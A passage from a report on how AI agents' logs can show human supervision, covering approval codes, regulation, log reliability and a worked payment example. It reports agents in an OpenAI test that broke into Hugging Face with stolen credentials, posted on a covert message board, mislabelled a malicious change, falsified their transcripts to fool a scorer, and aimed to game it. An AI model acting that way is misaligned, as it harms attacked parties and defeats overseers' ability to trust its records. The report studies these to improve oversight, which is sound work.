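| 6. Deployment command | 1 | 10:02:00 | 64 s |
| 7. Wait for permission | 6 | 10:02:00 | 4 s |
| 8. Execution | 6 | 10:02:04 | 60 s |

The agent worked for just over three minutes, and Lind took ten seconds in total to answer its two questions. If the agent had started a sub-agent to run the tests, the sub-agent's spans would appear under the tool call that started it, so an examiner could tell the two agents apart.

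OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which set standard field names for common facts. The field gen_ai.request.model holds the name of the requested model, and gen_ai.tool.name that of the tool. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as under development. Products use their own terms for approvals. Claude Code records "accept" or "reject", while OpenAI's Codex records "approved", "denied" or "aborted", according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*. A self-regulatory body that collected both would have to translate them into common terms, as the CAT's operator does with brokers' files.

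### What the products log by default

Claude Code exports these records to the firm only if someone turns the export on. Exporting traces requires a further setting because that feature is still in beta. Cline, another coding agent, also emits its events only after someone enables OpenTelemetry.

Even then, Claude Code hides most of the content by default. Lind's log would show that she allowed a shell command and that it succeeded, but not what the command was. If the agent had deployed the fix through a connector the shop had set up itself, the decision entry would name the tool only as "mcp_tool". Codex also hides the text of prompts by default. These defaults protect customers' data and trade secrets, which often appear in prompts and files. But a firm that keeps the defaults can't use the exported logs to find out exactly what its agent did.

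Even with detailed logging turned on, the standard entry for a tool call cuts each argument to 512 characters, less than a third of a 300-word email. A firm can keep the full text by saving its raw exchanges with the model, although Anthropic removes the model's extended thinking from those.

The firm decides where the exported records go and who can read them, and its administrators can fix the destination for every developer. The records may not identify who requested a task, however. When employees give Claude a task in a shared channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns firms not to rely on the user fields to identify the requester.

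How long the records last depends on who holds them. In 2025 Claude Code deleted the session transcripts on a developer's machine after 30 days by default, and OpenAI kept API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A firm that exports its logs decides how long to keep them. If Lind's shop relied on the defaults and a customer complained about the deployment two months later, the code history might be the only one of these records left.

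### How a person's decision appears

For each tool call, Claude Code uses codes to record whether the harness allowed it and where the decision came from. Anthropic uses the same codes in Cowork, its agent for office work.

| Code | Meaning when a person is using Claude Code interactively |
|---|---|
| user_temporary | The user clicked "Yes", for one action or for the rest of the session |
| user_permanent | The user clicked "Yes, and don't ask again" |
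| user_reject | The user clicked "No" |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the question without answering |
| hook | The firm's own script decided |
| config | A rule, a mode or an earlier permission decided, without a question |

The last code, "config", covers too many cases. Suppose Lind clicked "Yes, and don't ask again" for the test command on Monday. Monday's log shows her decision. From Tuesday, Claude Code marks each test run "config", as it would if an administrator had written the rule or if the tool were harmless. The entry doesn't show which case applies, so an examiner also needs Monday's log to find out who gave permission.

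When a program runs the session, Claude Code instead records "user_permanent" for every call that matches Lind's saved rule, as if she had just decided. An examiner could therefore count a thousand human approvals that all came from one click. The examiner would have to separate the interactive sessions from the rest before trusting the count.

Hooks are scripts that a firm can attach to points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic's documentation, one type runs before a tool call and can block it. A firm could write a hook that asks a manager for approval, or one that approves every tool call made before 5 p.m. The log would show the code "hook" for both. To tell them apart, the examiner would need the script, and the manager's answer from whatever system the script used.

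When Lind rejects a command, Claude Code records her decision but no result, because the command never ran. A report that lists only completed tool calls would omit her refusals, which are the clearest sign that she was paying attention.

A person who watches the agent closely and sees nothing wrong leaves almost no record. Claude Code measures how long a user spends typing and reading responses, but it doesn't link that time to a particular prompt. The measure therefore can't show that Lind was at her desk when the agent deployed the fix.

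### How often people approve, and how often they let go

Claude Code used to ask users to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, but doesn't give the sample size. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They may examine a plan more carefully because it is a single decision about the whole task, though a plan is also easier to disagree with than a command that lists files.

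By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for their approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 earlier requests. An automatic classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

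With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It's less clear how well the testers represent people like Lind. They were working on somebody else's code, in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than she would be with her own shop. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

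Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the study to justify a product change. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode the classifier checks each action, and the harness asks the user only if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people for approval. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

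Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

The change of default matters to a regulator whichever method is safer. Lind makes two decisions during her task with manual approval, but she would probably make none in auto mode, and the log would look the same whether she followed every step or was away.

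Anthropic's February study suggests that experienced users supervise differently. It covered interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

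Interruptions are better evidence of attention than routine approvals, because someone has to notice something before stepping in. But they don't always show concern about what the agent is doing. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. If an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns, her interruptions don't show whether she was watching during the other 91%.

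Outside Claude Code, Anthropic had to infer human involvement from single tool calls. Using a model, it classified 73% of the calls in the API sample as involving a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits because manual checks found that the model sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved.

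There is little independent evidence. According to Anthropic's summary, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures how long agents run between human inputs. This is practical, but it can't distinguish a user who is watching silently from one who has left.

### What the rules ask firms to log

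The European Union's AI Act will be the main law that specifically requires AI logs. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Banks and other financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. According to Zhao, the high-risk duties have been deferred to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

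These duties probably wouldn't apply to Lind's agent, because fixing a shop's website isn't a high-risk use. A deployer whose agent screens job applicants would have to meet them, and would break the six-month rule if it relied on a 30-day transcript.

The Act treats human oversight separately from logging. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 14 requires that those people can understand the system's limitations. But apart from a special rule for some biometric systems, the logging articles require only records of the system's events, not evidence that the overseer examined anything. A firm that kept perfect logs could still break the oversight rules by leaving an agent unsupervised, and the logs might not reveal it.

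Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, human oversight and transparency. The "pr" marks a draft, and Zhao describes standards bodies as still drafting their logging guidance in 2026. Neither standard is binding by itself. But if the European Commission formally recognises a finished European standard, firms that follow it are presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers, which gives them a strong reason to follow it.

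In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report comes closer to addressing people's role. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, lists keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. The consultancy iason reports that FINRA advises firms to consider whether they need to track agents' actions and restrict their access. FINRA calls its report a resource for members, and the report creates no new duties.

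The existing rules on supervision and record-keeping do bind brokers. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that firms should therefore log every intermediate tool call and treat these logs as records under Rule 17a-4. This law firm's advice goes further than FINRA has, but it is prudent. Ruppert describes brokers exploring agents that monitor surveillance alerts, the work that Velocity's staff neglected. If such an agent closed 1,000 alerts in a day, the broker would need its tool calls to show which trades it had looked at. To show that a person had checked any of its decisions, the broker would also need a record of that person's work, which is not on Snell & Wilmer's list of things to log.

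## How far can an agent's log be trusted as evidence?

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to refund a customer $80. The payment system is slow to respond, so the harness sends the request again and logs only the second attempt. Both requests go through, and the customer receives $160. Every entry in the harness's log is correct, but anyone relying on the log would think the shop had paid only once.

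How much a log is worth as evidence depends largely on who wrote it. Four writers could have recorded this refund:

| Writer | What its record shows | What it can omit or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A message that it refunded $80 | It can misunderstand, invent or conceal what it did |
| The harness | One request for $80, which succeeded | It can drop retries and refused requests, or log a false result |
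| The payment system | Two refunds of $80 from the shop's account | It often can't tell whether an agent or an employee sent them |
| The customer's bank | Two deposits of $80 | It has no record of requests that never reached it |

The lower records are worse evidence of why money moved but better evidence that it did, because they depend less on the agent and on the firm that runs it. If the shop runs its own payment system, however, an administrator could alter that record too, and it would deserve little more trust than the harness's log.

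Two short records that agree are usually stronger evidence than one detailed record. Suppose the harness logs a success in 95% of cases where a refund went through and in 10% of cases where it didn't. An entry multiplies the odds that the refund happened by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so an examiner who started at even odds would be about 90% sure. Adding the time and the request number to the entry barely helps, because the harness would fill in those fields for a false success too. If the bank's record is equally reliable and its mistakes are independent of the harness's, it multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, to about 90 to 1, or 99%. If the bank had copied the shop's file, the odds would stay at 9.5 to 1.

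### What agents report about their own work

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The agent labelled the change with an inaccurate description that would have seemed harmless to anyone who read only the label.

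The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the summary, suggested that it might make the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents had approved the change. In other work, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets.

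The investigators didn't catch any of their analysis agents lying, but they weren't confident they would have. Ordinary mistakes are enough to make an agent's summary poor evidence. A second agent's check helps less than it seems to, especially when both agents run on similar models. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These cases come from one unusual investigation, so they don't show how often a refund agent misreports its work.

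### When only the harness writes the record

An examiner who distrusts the agent's summary will turn to the harness's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that the harness could only add to. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

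Hash chains don't solve this problem, because they detect only changes made after a record is written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false records as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14, and all 28 records passed the chain's verification.

Some logs have gaps even though no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected them, prompted the model for one, and recorded neither the original reply nor the rejection. With one model, it rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the saved logs looked complete. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

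Readers rarely notice such problems. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records, then asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered records.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

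Gemini caught the most changes, but only by also flagging two in five of the unaltered records. The logs were still useful, because the models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs with them, compared with 17% or less from the finished code alone. A reader can therefore use a log to identify the fault without being able to tell whether the log is accurate.

### What a second writer adds

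Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. A program compared the two records, much as the CAT matches one firm's report of routing an order with another's report of receiving it. An entry found only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and one found only in the harness's log had been fabricated or changed.

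In the strictest test, where the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write. A regulator should probably expect similar false alarms with each new log format until such exceptions are added.

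The two records also need different sources of information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result as the harness's log. The record of programs included the exit code with which the test program reported failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing test.

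The method was tested only on tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and the comparison proves nothing if whoever runs the outside record alters it. The model provider's stored copies can guard against such changes. In the strictest test, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside record exactly. When a model that knew the checking rules wrote 100 false entries over two rounds, the original check missed 35. A version repaired after the first round caught all 50 false entries in the second.

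Zhao gives an invented example of what an examiner can conclude when two records disagree. An agent's signed log lists three external emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The log may be incomplete even though its signature is valid. Or a person may have sent the fourth email from the agent's account, and the gateway's list wouldn't show this if it records only the account.

Zhao also points out that some claims are easier to disprove than to prove. Suppose a firm claims that it authorised every email its agent sent in March. If the list of authorisations is complete, one confirmed email with no authorisation disproves the claim. Proving it requires a record that would have included any unauthorised email. The firm's own log isn't enough, because it would look the same if the agent had sent such an email and not logged it.

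Few public descriptions of agents mention an independent check. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's activity, but only four clearly showed a checker independent of the agent. Companies may have controls they don't describe, so these counts measure only what they disclose.

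### The experiments in *Auditable Agents*

A log can leave out what an examiner needs even when its writer is trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five properties that a record should have. Suppose an agent looks up customer files and sends an email that discloses something it shouldn't.

- Action recoverability means that the record includes the email, with enough detail to reconstruct it.
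- Lifecycle coverage means that it includes the surrounding stages. Perhaps a policy check blocked a first version, and a person approved the second.
- Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the record whether the agent followed a stated rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that an examiner can trace the email back through any other agents to the person who started the task.
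- Evidence integrity means protection against later changes, on a scale from none to digitally signed.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. For example, if the log doesn't record when people approved emails, a regulator can't tell from it whether approval came before sending. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable. That finding is more useful to a regulator than a guess because it identifies the field the firm should have logged.

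Nian and colleagues draw their evidence from three studies. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since an insecure program can still keep a detailed log. The survey of 16 frameworks in *Hearsay* measures the problem more directly.

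The second study tested a program called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such records. Aegis recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

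The third study tested what an examiner can recover when the logs are gone. For example, someone may copy a document written by several agents without the record of who wrote what. In the study's method, each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern set by a key, and an examiner with the keys can search for the patterns.

In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also estimated where each agent's passage began and ended, with scores of 0.81 to 0.84. This score is the number of tokens in both the true and the estimated passage, divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, if an agent wrote tokens 101 to 200 and the method picked out 111 to 210, the score would be 90 / 110, or 0.82. For the order of the agents' passages, the similarity scores were 0.91 to 0.95.

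In a harder test, the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. The method's accuracy in identifying the right agent was then only 21.5% to 24.5%. Other methods reached at most 4.2%, but a regulator couldn't discipline anyone based on a method that is usually wrong.

The recovered information also covers only text. It can suggest which agent drafted the email but not whether any agent sent it, and it can't settle whether anyone broke a rule. Recovering it depends on the firm having set up the patterns beforehand, and a firm that careful would probably have kept its logs. Nian and colleagues used their own tools in all three studies and didn't completely audit a single system.

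### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach was a much larger test of whether events can be reconstructed from records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues used two records to determine that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

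One was the message board itself. The agents left their messages in an internal store of software packages, which kept them as ordinary entries. OpenAI copied the store on 20 July. About 1.2 million entries began with "zz", the agents' own convention, and most were fragments of larger files. Once reassembled, they came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators estimated that the entries they hadn't classified included a few thousand more, which brings the total above 70,000.

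The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI found 1,196 of them by searching for the board's location in the store, and that number is close to the estimate of about 1,200 agents.

Different systems had written the two records, so the investigators could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, by the rule of three up to 3% of the 63,000 messages on the board, or about 1,900, could have come from other agents.

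Several things remained uncertain:

- Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' workspaces had erased it.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".
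- By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

The falsified calls that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. Skilful falsification would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. These calls also show that an agent can sometimes corrupt the harness's log, so the two writers are less independent than they appear.

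A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, from logs that the attackers left on an outside computing service. Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions, while the METR and Redwood researchers counted messages and agents, so comparing the totals can't confirm either one. Matching individual actions in Hugging Face's list with those in OpenAI's transcripts would be a better test.

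There are also fewer independent accounts than reports. METR and Redwood published one joint investigation, and OpenAI says its own technical report drew on their work. The outside investigators relied on data that OpenAI selected, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said no important removal went undisclosed. They spent six days on site, and METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

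### Records that existed before anyone acted

Missing records hampered the investigation, but they aren't why the attack went on for days. OpenAI's report describes several earlier occasions when the evidence was available.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence available | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
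| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | The new message board and the transcripts recorded the attack | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Staff noticed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | Investigated, contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

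Around 26 May, an internal team had also noticed an agent using an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. More detailed logs would have fixed neither failure, because people read the evidence on 27 June and misjudged it, and nobody recognised the evidence that accumulated from 8 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

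Hugging Face, the company under attack, shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed anything. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI-assisted detection system with first detecting the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

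Other cases are harder to judge from their dates alone. An agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 was discovered in August, and the government was not told until 10 September. If a log recorded the access on 18 June, it went undiscovered until August because nobody looked, but if someone had to reconstruct it later from other evidence, the delay was at least partly due to missing records. Better logs wouldn't have shortened the further delay in telling the government. The same distinctions apply to the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, since a disclosure date doesn't show when a log entry was first made or first read.

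### Reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can save this text, known as the chain of thought. It can help explain why an agent did something, a question that trading records leave open about traders. The actions in the Hugging Face breach would fit an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task, which makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely.

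An agent's reasoning shows what it believed, which may be false. The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an examiner who relied on the agents' reasoning would have wrongly reported that it did.

The reasoning may also have been candid because the agents didn't expect anyone to read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. A model that had learned to expect a reader might write something more flattering. Even so, only the agent writes its reasoning, so an examiner should look for actions in other records that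 fit the stated purpose.

Outsiders may not get to read the original text. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. They marked some passages whose meaning they couldn't work out.

The value of this evidence can also vary between models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that observers are less able to tell from its reasoning what it is doing. A firm that switched to such a model could keep the same log fields and still lose some of its evidence about why the agent acted.

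## What must a log contain to show that a human supervised an agent?

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent proposes to pay a supplier $48,000, and a finance manager named Mensah approves the payment at 10:03. At 10:07 the firm pays the supplier $58,000. The agent's log shows an approval and a successful payment with the same reference number. Both entries are true, but nobody approved a payment of $58,000.

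To decide whether a person supervised this payment, an examiner has to answer seven questions:

- What did the agent propose?
- Under whose authority did it act?
- Who could have stopped it?
- What did that person see?
- When did she decide, and could she still stop the payment then?
- What did she decide?
- Did the payment match what she approved?

Most of these questions follow from the earlier definition of supervision. The last is needed because approving one payment isn't supervising another.

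### The minimum fields

The table lists eleven fields drawn from these questions. The list as a whole is this report's proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. An asterisk marks a field that none of the published texts compared later in this section requires.

| Field | Content | Who writes it | False conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The tool, and every value that affects the outcome, such as payee and amount | Harness | The approval covered whatever the agent did later |
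| Authority | The permission, who gave it, its limits and its expiry | Authorisation server | The agent was allowed to act because its login worked |
| Power to stop* | Who could block or reverse the action at that moment, and how | Access-control system | The person named in the log could have intervened |
| Material shown* | What the approval screen displayed, and what the person opened | Approval software | The approver knew everything in the file |
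| Decision | Approved, rejected, changed or unanswered, and by whom | Authorisation server | A request that timed out had approval |
| Times | When the person saw the request, when she decided and when the action began | Approval software, authorisation server and payment system | The approval came first |
| Last chance to stop* | When it became impossible to block or undo the action | The system that carries out the action | A review the next morning was in time |
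| Type of supervision* | Individual approval, standing permission, live watching or none | Harness | A blank means that somebody checked, or that nobody did |
| Executed action | The same values as in the proposal, as carried out | The system that carries out the action | The action matched the approval |
| Shared identifier | One reference on the proposal, the decision and the action | All of these systems | An approval for one payment belongs to another |
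| Later review* | How many actions the reviewer chose from, how she chose, and what she found | Sampling software | Fifty clean results cover every action |

The harness writes only some of the fields, so that an examiner can compare its account with a second one. Zhao points to an older accounting control in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the firm records the approval separately. He suggests that guidance on agents should ask each firm to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

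The power to stop an action is easy to overstate, so the log has to show what the supervisor could do at that moment, and to which system. A firm may list Mensah as the responsible manager although her login lost its approval rights when she changed departments in May. Or she may have a button that pauses the agent but doesn't stop a payment the agent has already sent to the bank.

A useful log would mark which parts of the approval screen came from the agent and which came from the original invoice. If the screen displays only the agent's summary, "routine invoice, matches order", Mensah is relying on the agent's account of its own work. Marking the sources would also help supervisors like Hale, whose approval screen hid a change of bank details, show that the screen was at fault.

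Public descriptions of agents rarely show when during a task a person can step in. Shi and DiFranzo found this clearly described in only six of the 63 sources they reviewed. They note that a checkpoint records consent too late if it comes after a payment.

### The $48,000 payment

Here are the records for Mensah's payment. The example is invented, and the digests are shortened to four characters.

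| Time | Writer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Harness | Agent proposes payment T-71: $48,000 to supplier S-19 for the invoice with digest 3fa1. Supervision: individual approval |
| 10:01:10 | Access-control system | Mensah can block T-71 until the payment system sends it |
| 10:01:10 | Approval software | Shows Mensah the amount, the supplier and invoice 3fa1. She opens the invoice |
| 10:03:20 | Authorisation server | Mensah grants permission G-8: one payment of $48,000 to S-19 for invoice 3fa1, before 12:00 |
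| 10:07:00 | Payment system | Sends $58,000 to S-19 for invoice 9c20, citing T-71 and G-8. Nobody can recall it |
| 10:07:02 | Harness | T-71 succeeded, approved by Mensah |

After Mensah approved the payment, the agent found a revised invoice in the firm's inbox that added $10,000, and updated the amount. The harness kept the old reference number and permission. Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", because a value changes after someone checks it but before a program uses it.

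A program can find the problem by comparing the permission with the payment system's record:

| Check | Permission G-8 | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | S-19 | S-19 | Match |
| Amount | $48,000 | $58,000 | Mismatch |
| Invoice | 3fa1 | 9c20 | Mismatch |
| Time | From 10:03:20 until 12:00 | 10:07:00 | Within the period |
| Number of payments | One | One | Match |

The amount shows that the payment went wrong, and the invoice digest suggests why. An examiner can ask who sent the revised invoice, which might be a correction or a fraud.

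If the authorisation server had recorded only "Mensah approved T-71", every remaining check would have passed. More generally, Zhao argues that an approval must be tied to the exact values it covers.

Before concluding that nobody approved $58,000, the examiner must rule out a second permission. Mensah might have approved the revised amount at 10:06 in a separate request that the harness failed to cite. If the authorisation server's log is complete for that morning and contains no such permission, nobody approved the payment. If the firm lost that hour of the log, the examiner can't tell whether anyone did. Zhao would report the lost log as a record-keeping failure rather than an unapproved payment. This is fair to the firm, but it gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose logs. A regulator could remove that reason by making the penalty for losing an approval log at least as large as the penalty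 for an unapproved payment.

These records show that Mensah could block the payment, opened the right invoice and decided in time, which is good evidence that she supervised a payment of $48,000. Nobody supervised the extra $10,000, and she shouldn't take the blame for it. The records can't show how well she understood the invoice.

Some differences between an approval and a payment are harmless. The bank might add a $25 fee, or the exchange rate might move before a payment in euros goes out. A firm can allow for such differences by having Mensah approve "up to $48,100", or by stating a tolerance in its written policy. It must do so beforehand, because a firm that sets the tolerance after finding a mismatch can excuse any amount.

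The same comparison could have prevented the error if the payment system had made it before sending the money. The system could have blocked the $58,000 payment and prompted Mensah for permission again. Zhao recommends a similar check before an email is sent. A firm that already records the fields needed to detect a mismatch has most of what it needs to add such a check.

### Standing permissions

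Mensah can't approve every $30 order of printer paper. She might instead let the agent pay 40 regular suppliers up to $5,000 at a time, and no more than $30,000 a month in total, until 31 December. Each payment then cites this standing permission, and a program checks the supplier, the amount, the date and the running total.

Without the running total, an agent could split the $48,000 into ten payments of $4,800, each below the $5,000 limit. The monthly limit would block the seventh payment, which would bring the total to $33,600.

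An examiner can check a standing permission as precisely as an individual approval, provided the log includes the permission's limits. But a standing permission supports a weaker claim of supervision, because Mensah examined the list of suppliers and the limits and may never have seen any of the payments. If the log marked each payment "approved by Mensah", it would mislead readers in the same way as Claude Code's records of saved rules, described earlier. The field for the type of supervision prevents this.

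The log must also record any change to the permission. Suppose Mensah withdraws it on 3 June after a complaint, and the agent makes a payment on 4 June. If the log omits the withdrawal, the payment appears to be within the original limits and dates.

### Reviews after the event

A firm may also have someone review a sample of actions later. Whether this counts as supervision depends on whether the action can still be undone. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a reviewer who checks the deletions on the second day can restore a file. But if the reviewer discovers the $58,000 payment the next morning, the firm can only ask the supplier to return the money.

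People can still supervise an agent by reviewing its actions afterward. For example, a reviewer who finds that the agent accepts revised invoices without asking can narrow its permissions. The log should link her finding to the change, because otherwise an examiner can't tell whether the review had any effect.

The sample means little without the total. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 payments and finds nothing wrong. If they were chosen at random from 2,000, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 3%, or 60 payments. If the reviewer picked the 100 herself, perhaps because their paperwork was tidy, the result shows almost nothing about the other 1,900. The sampling software should therefore record the full list, the selection method and the chosen payments before the reviewer opens any of them.

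### Recording that nobody supervised

When nobody supervises an action, the log should contain the value "none". A blank could mean that nobody looked, that the software failed to record a review, or that someone deleted the record. Nian and colleagues describe this ambiguity for every stage of an agent's work and suggest that resolving it may require explicit markers.

The harness has to write this value when the action takes place, before any later sample is drawn. If a reviewer checks the payment a week later, the sampling software should add a new record and leave "none" in place. Changing the original entry to "reviewed" would suggest that someone had examined the payment before it went out.

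Software that reads the records also has to treat missing evidence correctly. Kainan and Hershman give an example from GitHub, a service that many companies use to manage code. A firm can require a check to pass before anyone merges a change, but GitHub accepts a check that reports "skipped" or "neutral". If the program looking for evidence of a review finds none and reports "skipped", GitHub allows the merge. They recommend that the program report a failure instead.

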